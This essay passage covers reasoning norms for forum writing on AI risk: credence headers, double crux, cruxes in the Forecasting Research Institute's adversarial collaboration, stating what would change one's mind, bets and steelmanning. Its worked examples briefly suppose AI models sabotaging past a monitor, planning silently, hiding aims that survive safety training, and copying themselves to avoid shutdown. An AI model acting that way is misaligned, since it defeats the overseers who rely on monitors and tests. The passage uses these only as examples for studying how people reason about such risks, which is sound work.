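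One suggestion, made in response to Klein, is that authors report how a credence has changed as well as its current value. This gives readers something to check even if the claim itself won't be settled for decades. If an author went from 30% to 60% after reading about a new experiment, the odds in favour of the claim rose from 3:7 to 3:2, a factor of 3.5, and readers can ask whether the experiment was that informative. Authors can also add predictions about the coming year, though a good record on those would not show that they are right about 2070.

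### Forgotten caveats

Readers who take a header seriously may later remember the claim but forget the doubt. One critic of headers based this objection on source amnesia, in which people remember a fact but not where it came from. The critic also had the impression that Alexander's readers cite his heavily hedged posts as freely as his others, and that people treat LessWrong posts as more authoritative than their headers warrant. However, the critic couldn't remember any examples.

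Research on memory only partly supports the objection. In one experiment, participants learned facts from two experimenters. Healthy participants rarely forgot that a fact had come from one of the two, but they often forgot which one. It is unclear which kind of detail a header resembles. Readers might forget "60%" as easily as they would an experimenter's identity, yet still remember that the post was generally speculative. A defender of headers suggested that they give readers this general sense by telling them at the start that they are about to read ideas to play with.

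Studies of misinformation offer a closer comparison, because they test warnings that come before the text. People often keep relying on a false report even after reading and remembering a correction. A warning at the start that explained this effect in detail reduced that reliance more than a general reminder that the media don't always check their facts. Neither warning eliminated the effect, nor did combining the detailed one with an alternative explanation of the events. A header may similarly weaken the impression a post leaves without making it safe to publish careless claims. The comparison is loose, however, because those readers later learned that the report was false, whereas a claim stated with 60% confidence may well be true.

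Readers can also give caveats too much weight. In a study of 320 undergraduates, those who read claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism became less certain that vaccines are safe, and more likely to think that experts were unsure. An alignment author who mentions a weak counterargument out of fairness could give newcomers a similarly false impression of how divided researchers are.

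Readers who ignore an old header may also be justified. If a post has become popular and its main claim has survived a lot of criticism, the claim may deserve more confidence than its author first gave it. This depends on who the critics were, because a thousand readers who don't know the relevant research can all miss the same mistake.

Writers can help keep a claim and its uncertainty together by stating both in the sentence that people are most likely to quote. "There is a 60% chance that monitors will fail" keeps its number unless somebody deliberately cuts it, whereas anyone who copies "monitors will fail" from the middle of a post omits the uncertainty stated in the header. Even when the number is in the sentence, the wording may change in retelling, as Hubinger's "more than 10%" did.

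### Researchers reading long posts

Most participants in these experiments were students, online workers or members of the public, and they read a sentence or a short article. Few were likely to know more than the adviser. Alignment researchers can often judge an argument for themselves, so an author's confidence should sway them less. That advantage shrinks outside their own specialism. A researcher who studies the inner workings of models may be little better than a layperson at judging a forecast about Chinese AI policy.

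Forum readers also see things that the experiments left out, such as the author's name, the post's karma and the comments. A critical comment can give readers feedback on the author's accuracy if it exposes a mistake, and high karma might affect them as a second adviser saying "likely" would. Regular users may be less impressed by a percentage than newcomers are, because they have seen so many, or more impressed if they have come to regard percentages as a mark of a careful thinker.

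In Klein's example, the header gives the claim 60%, but the 5,000 words below it are written as if the matter were settled. Participants in the experiments on percentages read a number with no long argument after it. After 20 minutes of forceful argument, a reader could easily be surer than the author, perhaps more because of the argument than the header. An author who is only 60% sure can reduce this risk by using part of the post to explain how the claim could turn out to be false.

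## Cruxes and the double crux method

To explain how a claim could be false, authors can start with its cruxes, the beliefs they couldn't give up without substantially changing their view of the claim. In the invented post on monitors, the crux is that models can plan without writing the plan out.

### Premises, reasons and topics

Whether a premise is a crux depends on the person, since someone who gives it up may have another argument for the same conclusion. Carlsmith's six premises were probably all cruxes for him, because he gave a probability of only a percentage point or two to AI systems seizing power in ways that didn't fit them. A reader who thinks those other ways are the main danger could reject one of the premises and stay just as worried.

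A reason is anything that counts in favour of a view, and most reasons are too weak to be cruxes. For example, the monitor post's author had seen a small model carry out a three-step plan without writing it down. If that test proved faulty, the author might be a little less sure that models can plan silently, but could still believe it on other evidence.

People can also disagree about a topic that has no bearing on their main dispute. Two researchers who argue about monitors may disagree about how fast AI will improve, but that question isn't a crux for either of them unless the answer would change that researcher's mind about monitors.

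Debaters have a motive to blur these distinctions, because naming their crux shows opponents which point to attack. In *Double Crux*, a chapter of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) handbook, Sabien notes that someone who wants to win may hide the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points so that the opponent wastes time on the other ten.

### The procedure

In CFAR's method, two people who disagree about a claim A look for a double crux, a second claim B that they also disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. CFAR published a five-step account of the method in 2016. In the example that follows, Alice and Bob work at an AI company and disagree about whether its monitor is good enough.

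1. Find a disagreement. Opposite views will do, and so will different degrees of confidence, such as 60% and 90%.
2. Make it concrete. Alice and Bob define their terms and pick a specific case. "Is the monitor good enough?" becomes claim A, that no serious sabotage by the company's new model will get past the monitor in its first year of use.
3. Look for double cruxes. Each first lists their own cruxes alone, so that neither anchors on the other's, and then they compare lists. They settle on B, that the model can't carry out a long plan without writing it down. Alice believes B and Bob doubts it.
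4. Check the crux, which CFAR calls "resonating". Each spends time imagining that B is true and then that it is false, and notices any reluctance to change their view of A. Reluctance suggests that something else is holding the view up.
5. Repeat. If B is hard to settle, they look for a more concrete claim beneath it, such as that the model fails ten-step tasks when testers stop it from writing out its reasoning.

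Sabien considers a double crux successful when the pair accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about A. Alice and Bob reach this point when both think the monitor will probably hold if B is true and probably won't if B is false. They can then stop arguing and run the test.

CFAR distinguishes a strong version of double crux, in which both people know the method and have agreed to use it, from a weak version, in which only one of them does. In the weak version, a request to discuss "the underlying reasons for our beliefs" may sound like a trap to someone who is already angry, so CFAR advises going first and exposing one's own reasons. Forum posts nearly always fall under the weak version, since writers can state their own cruxes but must wait for readers to supply theirs.

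### The method in probabilities

Taken literally, CFAR's two conditionals, "if B, then A" and "if not B, then not A", make A and B equivalent, and anyone who accepted both would have to give A and B the same probability. Few beliefs fit together that tightly. Probabilities allow a looser link. Write P(A|B) for the probability of A if B is true. Then

P(A) = P(A|B) × P(B) + P(A|not B) × P(not B)

Alice and Bob agree that the monitor has a 90% chance of holding (A) if the model can't plan silently (B), and a 30% chance if it can. Alice gives B 80% and Bob gives it 20%. Alice's credence in A is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78, and Bob's is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.42. The 36-point gap comes entirely from their disagreement about B. Once a test settles B, they will both give A 90% or both give it 30%.

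If Bob instead thought the monitor was too weak a model to follow a long plan even when it can read the plan, B would matter much less to him. Say he gives A a 50% chance if B is true and 40% if it is false. With his credence in B unchanged at 20%, his credence in A is still 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.42.

| | Alice | Bob, first version | Bob, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 78% | 42% | 42% |
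| B turns out true | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| B turns out false | 30% | 30% | 40% |

The two Bobs report the same credences in A and B, so those numbers can't distinguish them. But settling B barely changes the second Bob's credence in A. If B is true, the gap between him and Alice widens to 40 points, and if B is false, Alice ends up more doubtful of A than he is. B is therefore a crux only for Alice, which step 4 is meant to catch before anyone spends a month on the test. The pair would do better to examine how well the monitor interprets long plans.

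### Beliefs that rest on many weak reasons

A common objection is that most beliefs are like the second Bob's, with many modest supports and no single crux. CFAR concedes that this happens. When each person has "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", it advises them to say so and carry on as best they can.

As a numerical example of the concession, suppose A is true if and only if at least five of eight independent claims about the monitor are true. Alice thinks each claim is 70% likely, and Bob thinks each is 40% likely.

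| | Alice's credence in A | Bob's credence in A |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 81% | 17% |
| One claim turns out true | 87% | 29% |
| One claim turns out false | 65% | 10% |
| Two claims turn out false | 42% | 4% |

Settling one claim closes only about a tenth of the gap, and no single result brings Alice below 50%, so the objection is right about single cruxes. But evidence can still change Alice's mind, because two failures together are enough to make her think A is probably false. A belief like this needs more tests, and an author who holds one could truthfully write that any two of these failures would change their mind.

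The assumption that the eight claims are independent is also doubtful. Alice is more hopeful than Bob about every one of them, which would be an odd coincidence if they had nothing in common. Perhaps Alice trusts the company's engineers and Bob doesn't. That would be a crux after all, though harder to test than any of the eight claims.

### When to use it, and whether it works

CFAR's staff recommended double crux for some disagreements but not all. One staff member, Dan, listed six that suited it, including whether LessWrong posts should start with a note on epistemic effort, whether two founders should put most of their startup's efforts into improving the product, and whether two housemates should have music at their dinner party. In all six, both people will act on the answer and want to get it right. They can't look it up, and each person's experience is one of the better sources available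 to the other. Both probably began without a clear model of their own reasoning.

Alignment disputes usually have the first two features. The last is less common among established researchers, many of whom have spent years writing their reasoning down, so they may learn less from the exercise than two newcomers would.

Double crux can also go wrong when participants treat each other's beliefs as their main source of information. A reader of Sabien's chapter described a disagreement with several rationalists who practised double crux, and compared it to people who know no medicine arguing about whether a surgeon is cutting correctly. The reader complained that the rationalists searched their own beliefs for a testable crux when they could have opened a textbook.

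In a comment on Ray's short restatement of the method on LessWrong, the user clone of saturn argued that disagreements between reasonable people are almost always too easy or too hard for double crux. If two people disagree about the longitude of Tokyo, they can look it up. Disagreements about spanking children may come from different values, and people who agree to let a statistic about later earnings decide have probably picked a crux that neither of them cares about. The method would then suit only factual questions with ambiguous evidence, which clone of saturn thought were rare. They may be rare in everyday disagreements, but alignment has many of them, such as whether models can plan silently.

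A defender of the method answered that many LessWrong users and about 1,000 CFAR trainees had found that it solved problems they often had. The user clone of saturn replied that plenty of smart people also endorse homeopathy, and that self-reports were not enough. When another user, Said Achmiz, asked for real examples that anyone could read online, the defender offered hypothetical ones about road rage and messy kitchens. This was weak support for a technique whose teachers stress observable evidence, though private conversations leave few public records.

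In a chapter with the epistemic status "Preliminary/tentative", Sabien says that the method has yet to receive formal study. No trial seems to have been published since. One would not be hard to design. Researchers could assign pairs who disagree to either double crux or an ordinary discussion, then ask each person for P(A|B) and P(A|not B) to see whether the two people in each pair had come to agree on them. The ordinary-discussion group should also be told to cooperate, since any benefit of double crux might come simply from people no longer trying to win.

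### Personal cruxes and looser uses of the word

Cruxes entered alignment writing mostly through individual authors setting out their own. In January 2020 Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, gave a talk to Stanford's effective altruism club, and the next month he posted an edited transcript as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. Shlegeris (2020) promised to present the argument that compelled him to work on AI safety, as he thought of it himself, "rather than the argument that should compel you or anyone else".

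His case for his choice of work depended on five claims: that artificial general intelligence would matter enormously; that it had a decent chance of arriving soon, before any other technology of comparable importance; that it posed an alignment problem people could and must think about in advance; that developers would use a solution if they had one; and that his own research was making progress towards one. Each claim was a crux because this case would have failed if any of them were false.

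Shlegeris's list gave only his own cruxes. Another alignment researcher enjoyed the post but had different ones. The fifth claim mattered less to that researcher, because research done now can also train people for later and build the field's credibility. A reader who treated the list as the case for AI safety in general would have wrongly thought that refuting one item refuted everyone's case.

The term "crux" has since loosened, and some of that began at CFAR. In the 2016 account, learning that B was false had to be "sufficient" to make the holder reject A. In Sabien's later chapter, B needs only "the potential" to change either person's mind, which is true of almost any decent reason. On the forums, "crux" now often means any important point. "The main crux is timelines" doesn't specify which belief about timelines matters or which way it would shift the author's conclusion. Readers can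 check for a real crux by asking what the author would conclude if it were false, and if the post gives no hint, "crux" there just means "important".

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried systematically to find and measure cruxes about AI risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its earlier tournament on threats to humanity, in which specialists and superforecasters argued for four months without either side materially changing the other's views. Some critics suspected that the participants had never properly understood each other. So the institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and more help, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

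The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended most of the worried group. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, usually with a moderator.

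In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, a crux was a question that would have an answer by 2030. From about 250 ideas, they chose 33 for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each and four for longer work. Participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk if the answer was "yes". The researchers calculated the risk estimate for "no" from those answers.

They scored each question in two ways. The value of information is roughly how far a person expects to move on learning the answer:

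P(C) × |P(U|C) − P(U)| + P(not C) × |P(U|not C) − P(U)|

Here C is a "yes" answer and U is the catastrophe. By this formula, the first Bob would expect his estimate to move 19 points when he learns whether the model can plan silently, and the second Bob would expect his to move only 3. Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version because they thought a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. Their other score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people would expect their estimates to be after learning the answer.

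Unlike CFAR's definition, both scores account for how likely each answer is. If AI systems killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. Many people would call that a crux, but it scored low because the median sceptic gave it about a 0.2% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags".

The question that brought the sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. It had a typical effect on the pair given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

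| METR's conclusion | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Models have these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| No such finding | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which combine to about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.22 points, or 5.35% of the gap, on their logarithmic measure. Either way the reduction is small, and Blake hardly contributes to it because, like the second Bob, Blake would believe almost the same thing whatever the answer. The best shared question in the study was therefore not a double crux for this pair in CFAR's sense. It narrows the gap mainly because Yael will worry less if years pass without the finding.

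Several familiar topics of debate were not cruxes. Whether US economic growth averages 4% up to 2030 made no difference to the median person on either side, nor did a law requiring tests of AI systems before release. Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For worried participants, the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their risk estimates. If they did, the median worried participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues expect this question to widen the gap, since the researchers will probably not halve their estimates and the worried side would then become more worried.

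Participants hardly changed their views. The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's went from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention AI had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release. Only one of the six clearly cited something learned about the risk itself, which was how often other species had died out after humans arose. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why views changed so little, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

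Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after 2030. Both sides thought AI would probably outdo humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. They also gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the median sceptic and 40% for the median worried participant. But the worried side expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. This outlook resembles Alice's general trust in the engineers. It could underlie dozens of smaller disagreements, and no test result due by 2030 would settle whether it is right.

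The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and no comparison group, so it can't show whether looking for cruxes works better than ordinary argument. Still, it shows that intelligent people can spend weeks looking for cruxes, with moderators, and find nothing that would soon settle much of their disagreement.

Scientists who run experiments with their opponents report more changes of belief. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked scholars who had done this whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. These are the scholars' own accounts of themselves and their colleagues, but the difference makes sense because they had new data, while the forecasters had only found questions whose answers were years away.

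The institute has kept working on such questions. Wharton's page on Philip Tetlock, one of the researchers, lists a 2025 journal article on two adversarial collaborations about AI risk. In a pilot survey with the institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how various hypothetical test results would change their forecasts of AI speeding up its own development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists had done about equally well overall on 38 questions from the original tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records give little reason to prefer either side's view of 2100.

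According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, more of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, and the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views on the long-term risks. The question about METR's conclusions resolves at the end of that year. If there has been no such finding by then, Yael's estimate should have fallen to about 19%.

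## Saying in advance what would change your mind

Yael gave a risk estimate for each possible answer to the question about METR. Few forum authors are this specific when they say what would change their minds. The convention is to name an observation, rather than just a crux, which is a belief, and ideally to say how much that observation would change the author's view.

### Falsifiability as a writing norm

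The idea comes from the philosophy of science. In *Science*, Karl Popper (1957) recalled asking in 1919 when a theory counts as scientific. He answered that it must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would show it to be wrong. Einstein's theory of gravity met this standard because astronomers would have refuted it if they had found that starlight doesn't bend near the Sun.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Making beliefs pay rent (in anticipated experiences)*, applied a similar test to everyday beliefs. In his example, two people argue about whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Both would expect a recorder left beside the tree to pick up the same thing, so they disagree only about what "sound" means. Yudkowsky advises people to ask what a belief leads them to expect and, better still, what it rules out.

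Authors can follow this advice and still publish claims that nobody can test. Replying to a reader, Yudkowsky accepted that many true beliefs may have no evidence behind them, though nobody could tell them apart from the far larger number of false ones. An author writing about machines that don't exist yet can at least say which result on today's models would count against the argument.

### Evidence for and against

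Suppose an author assigns a 30% probability to H, the claim that some leading AI model has a hidden aim that survived its developer's safety training. Let E be the event that an outside evaluator reports such an aim by the end of 2027. The author thinks E is 60% likely if H is true and 20% likely if H is false. The second figure is above zero because evaluators can mistake odd behaviour for an aim.

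P(E) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.32

P(H|E) = (0.6 × 0.3) / 0.32 ≈ 0.56

P(H|not E) = (0.4 × 0.3) / 0.68 ≈ 0.18

A report would raise the author's credence by 26 points, and silence would lower it by 12. Silence is about twice as likely, so the expected rise and the expected fall cancel out. The identity that linked Alice's two credences confirms this:

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E) ≈ 0.56 × 0.32 + 0.18 × 0.68 ≈ 0.30

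An author who writes "if an evaluator reports a hidden aim, I'll go up to 56%" should also say what they will believe if no report appears. Suppose they see a 32% chance of a report and plan to stay at 30% without one. Their average credence at the end of 2027 will then be 0.32 × 0.56 + 0.68 × 0.30, or about 38%. Someone who expects to believe 38% later has no good reason to say 30% now. They should either raise the figure today or plan to lower their credence in H if no report appears.

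Yudkowsky named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He uses the example of Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches pretend to be virtuous. Anyone who followed a single trial heard only one of these arguments. Yudkowsky writes that this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

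Writers on AI risk can make the same mistake with safety tests by treating a failure as a sign that a model is dangerous and a pass as a sign that it is hiding something. The two results of one test can't both be evidence of danger, though a pass may be very weak evidence of safety. If models with hidden aims pass 95% of the time and other models pass 99% of the time, a pass lowers a 30% credence that a model has hidden aims only to 29%, while a failure raises it to 68%.

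### Empty and usable statements

The following sentence is empty, because the author can decide afterwards what counts as strong:

> I would worry more about hidden aims if I saw strong evidence of them.

With the figures above, the author could write:

> I think there is a 30% chance that some leading model has a hidden aim that survived its safety training. If METR or a government institute reports such a model by the end of 2027, based on its behaviour in at least three unrelated tasks, I will raise that to about 56%. If neither does, I will lower it to about 18%.

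Readers can check whether the report exists, and they know when to check and how much the author's view should have changed in either case. The author has also chosen the threshold of three tasks before knowing what the evaluators will find.

By this standard, the invented post on monitors does fairly well. Its author promises to lower their credence from 70% to 30% if someone repeats the test on a model ten times the size and the monitor gets no worse. But the promise has no date and covers only one result. Suppose the author gives that result a 25% chance if someone runs the test, and suppose a model of this size is still too small to settle the prediction. The opposite result should then raise the author's credence to about 83%, since 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.83 ≈ 0.70.

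### The true rejection

Authors can state a precise condition in good faith and still be wrong about what would change their minds. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Is that your true rejection?*, describes people who dismissed his views on superintelligence because he had no PhD. He doubted that this was their real reason, since nobody mentioned it when he wrote about human rationality. He uses "true rejection" to mean whatever actually caused someone to reject an idea, which may be only that it sounded like science fiction. When people are asked for a reason afterwards, they may come up with a respectable one that played no part in their rejection.

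Yudkowsky's real example is Eric Drexler, who proposed a form of nanotechnology and whose critics demanded technical details and a PhD. Drexler spent six years working out the details and got the PhD. As far as Yudkowsky heard, none of the critics changed their minds. This is weak evidence, because some may have done so without his hearing about it, and others may have read the details and found them unconvincing. "Come back when you have a PhD" can also mean that a PhD is only the minimum the speaker would require. Authors who state a condition should say whether meeting it would be enough to change their minds or is only a minimum requirement.

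Yudkowsky expects the true sources of a lasting disagreement to be hard to communicate or expose. His examples include intuitions that people can't put into words, habits picked up from a profession and the fear of admitting a past mistake. A participant in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate about when advanced AI will arrive, admitted that their views depended heavily on whom they had talked with most recently. After talking with certain colleagues, they put superintelligence decades away. Naming a benchmark score as the thing that would change their mind would have misled readers, because another conversation was more likely to change it.

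### Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote on his podcast's site that language models lacked the basic ability to learn on the job. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get them to do small tasks for the podcast, and whatever they learned about his preferences was gone by the end of the session. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 one could learn white-collar work as easily as a person does. His example of the second was an AI video editor that, after six months, understands what works for the audience.

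Two people who replied thought AI could get around this obstacle. One, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, argued that AI would first speed up AI research, which would soon produce models that learn on the job. The other, Ryan Greenblatt, thought full automation of AI research would probably come before AI that learns as efficiently as the best humans. But Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, found it "super implausible" that automated researchers would discover the algorithm for AGI while lacking learning abilities that children have.

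Eleven months later Patel accepted it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's progress in mathematics, where in three years it went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He grants that AI has done best on precisely stated problems, but he thinks such problems matter even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly care whether a new method makes training more efficient or models smarter.

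The obstacle Patel named in 2025, that AI can't learn on the job as people do, is still there. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". Anyone who expected him to change his mind only once AI could learn on the job would have been surprised by the announcement. He gave up his December belief that AI could not automate research without first gaining this ability. Progress in mathematics is relevant to that belief because AI solved famous problems without it.

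Suppose Patel had written in December 2025 that he would take automated researchers seriously if AI solved a famous open problem. The Millennium Prize solution would have met his condition, and readers could have checked whether he changed his mind. As it is, they have to rely on his own account of what persuaded him. His new view can be tested, because he expects AI with general, human-like abilities within a year of the system that automates AI research. He should change his mind again if AI still can't edit his videos three years after that system arrives.

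His timing is open to criticism too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of that month's forecast revisions, including Patel's, but thought many of them should have come months earlier. METR had just reported, after three months inside Anthropic, that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before. Mowshowitz asked what people had expected such a report to say. Someone already 90% sure of that finding should have made most of the revision before the report came out. If the report still changed their forecast a lot, they had either been less sure than they thought or had ignored their own expectations.

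### Conditions missed and conditions still open

Clear examples of alignment researchers saying in advance what would change their minds are hard to find. Greenblatt's 2025 post on GPT-5 comes close, because he took models' failure to manage eight-hour tasks by August as evidence against very fast progress. But the same post gives both the threshold and the result, so a reader would need an earlier text to confirm that he set the threshold in advance.

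Two other forecasters have made predictions that readers can check at the end of 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at more than 50%.

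These predictions would be more useful if the forecasters also said how much they would update. Suppose that Kokotajlo's figure is 60%, with 40 points of it falling in 2027, and that 10 points of Erdil's 20% fall in 2027. If the year passes without an explosion, Kokotajlo should drop to 0.20 / 0.60, or 33%, and Erdil to 0.10 / 0.90, or 11%. The gap between them would shrink from 40 points to 22 without either having heard a new argument.

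### Preregistration and bets

Scientists who preregister a study file their hypothesis and planned analysis in a public registry before they see the data. People who bet agree on terms and a stake. Both are firmer commitments than a line in a forum post, but they involve more work or risk.

| | Cost to the author | Who holds the author to it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in a post | A few minutes | Any reader who remembers it |
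| Preregistration | Detailed planning, and less freedom to change the analysis later | Referees and readers who compare the paper with the dated plan |
| Bet | The stake, and time spent agreeing on terms | The other party, who wants to be paid |

Researchers who preregister a study can't try several analyses and report the one that suits them without readers noticing. A forum author who promises to update on "my test" can still choose the analysis afterward. But researchers seldom state in a preregistered plan how far each result would shift their beliefs, which is the most useful part of a good forum statement.

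A bet gives people a reason to be careful because they lose money if they are wrong. Bets work best when both sides can tell whether the event happened. In 2025 two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, forecast that by the end of 2026 a person could tell an AI to do their taxes and it would gather the receipts, ask about doubtful cases and file the form. Dwarkesh Patel explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast's site why he would bet against it. The forecast is detailed enough for a judge to decide who was right.

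Larger claims are harder to bet on. Nobody could collect their winnings after human extinction, and a bet on AGI usually needs a substitute that is easier to measure. One blog commenter, discussing a forecast that gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, proposed a bet at 3 to 1 that employment in knowledge work would have fallen 5% by the end of that year. The odds match the forecast, but employment could hold steady even if AI were able to do the work in 2027, since employers might take years to adopt it. Authors who state what would change their minds can avoid this problem, because they can say how much a fall in employment would shift their view without treating it as the same thing as AGI.

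### Reinterpreting a condition afterwards

After the event, an author can nearly always find a reason why a condition was not really met. In one case discussed on LessWrong, someone had asked for a report in a scientific journal that prayer had regrown a leg, and their opponent had one from 1880. The first person then wanted to add that the journal must be recent. One user thought such loopholes were too easy to leave and too tempting for opponents to exploit, and opposed bets partly for that reason.

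The user had a point, because nobody can foresee every loophole. It would also be foolish to believe in the leg just to keep one's word. Popper faced the same problem with scientific theories. He accepted that a theory's supporters can always save it by reinterpreting it or adding an assumption, but thought that doing so lowers its scientific standing.

In December 2025, Patel defended some moving of the goalposts. In 2020 he would have been certain that a model like Gemini 3 could automate half of knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that he had misunderstood what the work requires, and he predicted that by 2030 he would be naming further missing abilities. Revising a test this way is reasonable as long as something other than the author's opinion can show that the old test was wrong. Otherwise, the author could add requirements forever. Patel used revenue as his check. Knowledge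 workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies should be willing to spend trillions on AI that could replace them.

Writing the condition down lets readers see when this happens, though it doesn't prevent it. If an author first asked for a journal article and now asks for a recent one, readers can compare the two requests and judge whether the change is fair. One such change is little evidence against an author, but someone who makes one every time is either bad at predicting what would persuade them or unwilling to be persuaded. Readers have to go back to the old posts to notice the pattern. Reinstein's tool for collecting "what would change my mind" lines could save them some of that work, especially if it also recorded what happened next.

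## Steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test

When authors answer critics, they are more likely to misdescribe the critics' views than their own. LessWrong users disagree about whether to report a critic's argument as it stands or improve it first.

### Four ways to restate an argument

Steelmanning an argument means strengthening it before answering it. The name is a play on the straw man, which Walton's *The straw man fallacy* defines as misrepresenting what someone is committed to in order to refute them.

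The principle of charity, an older idea from philosophy, is that readers should take an unclear statement in the most reasonable sense its words allow. Strictly speaking, a charitable reader can choose between two meanings of a premise but can't add a new premise.

The economist Bryan Caplan described the Ideological Turing Test on Econlib in 2011. He adapted Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a human to test whether people can pass for their ideological opponents. Fellow economist Paul Krugman had said that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives couldn't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and vote on who was faking. Krugman would then do the same among libertarians. Caplan was willing to bet that he would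 fool more voters than Krugman would.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularised Rapoport's rules for criticism, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Critics should first restate the other person's position so clearly and fairly that the other person thanks them for it. They should then list points of agreement and anything they have learned, and only then criticise. A reader's comment on Econlib describes debates at the Long Now Foundation in which debaters similarly had to restate their opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction.

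| Practice | Whose argument results | Who judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle of charity | The author's, in its most reasonable reading | The reader |
| Steelmanning | Partly or wholly the critic's | The critic |
| Ideological Turing Test | The opposing side's | People on that side, who don't know who is speaking |
| Rapoport's rules | One particular opponent's | That opponent |

The choice of judges matters. The Alignment Forum's *Ideological Turing Tests* page refers to fooling "outside observers", whereas Caplan wanted partisans to vote. A liberal posing as a conservative will probably find it easier to fool other liberals than conservatives. It also matters whether the judges know who is speaking. When the libertarian law professor Ilya Somin tried to argue like a liberal, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing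 Test* (2011), he attributed this partly to readers knowing in advance that he was a libertarian.

### One sceptical argument in three versions

Take a common argument against worrying about AI:

> AI has no desires, so it cannot seek power.

A straw man of it might be:

> Computers only do what we tell them, so nothing can go wrong with AI.

The sceptic said nothing about accidents or misuse, so listing software disasters does not answer the argument. This version is useful only if somebody holds it. Econlib reports Caplan's point that an argument is not a straw man if the critic's actual opponent makes it. But refuting that opponent does not answer better sceptics, and a critic who pretends it does is attacking a "weak man".

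The sceptic would probably accept this version:

> To seek power, you have to want something. Wanting is a feeling, and software has no feelings. When an AI system seems to seek power, people are reading human motives into it.

A likely crux is whether seeking power requires feelings. A critic can reply to the sceptic that a chess program tries to control the centre of the board because that helps it win, even though it feels nothing. An AI system with a long task might similarly acquire money or access to computers because they help it finish. If the sceptic answers that this isn't what they mean by "seek", the two disagree about a word and can move on to what AI systems will do.

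A steelman could go like this:

> Software can pursue goals without having feelings. But developers train today's systems mostly on short tasks, and power that outlasts a task earns no reward, so these systems probably won't seek lasting power.

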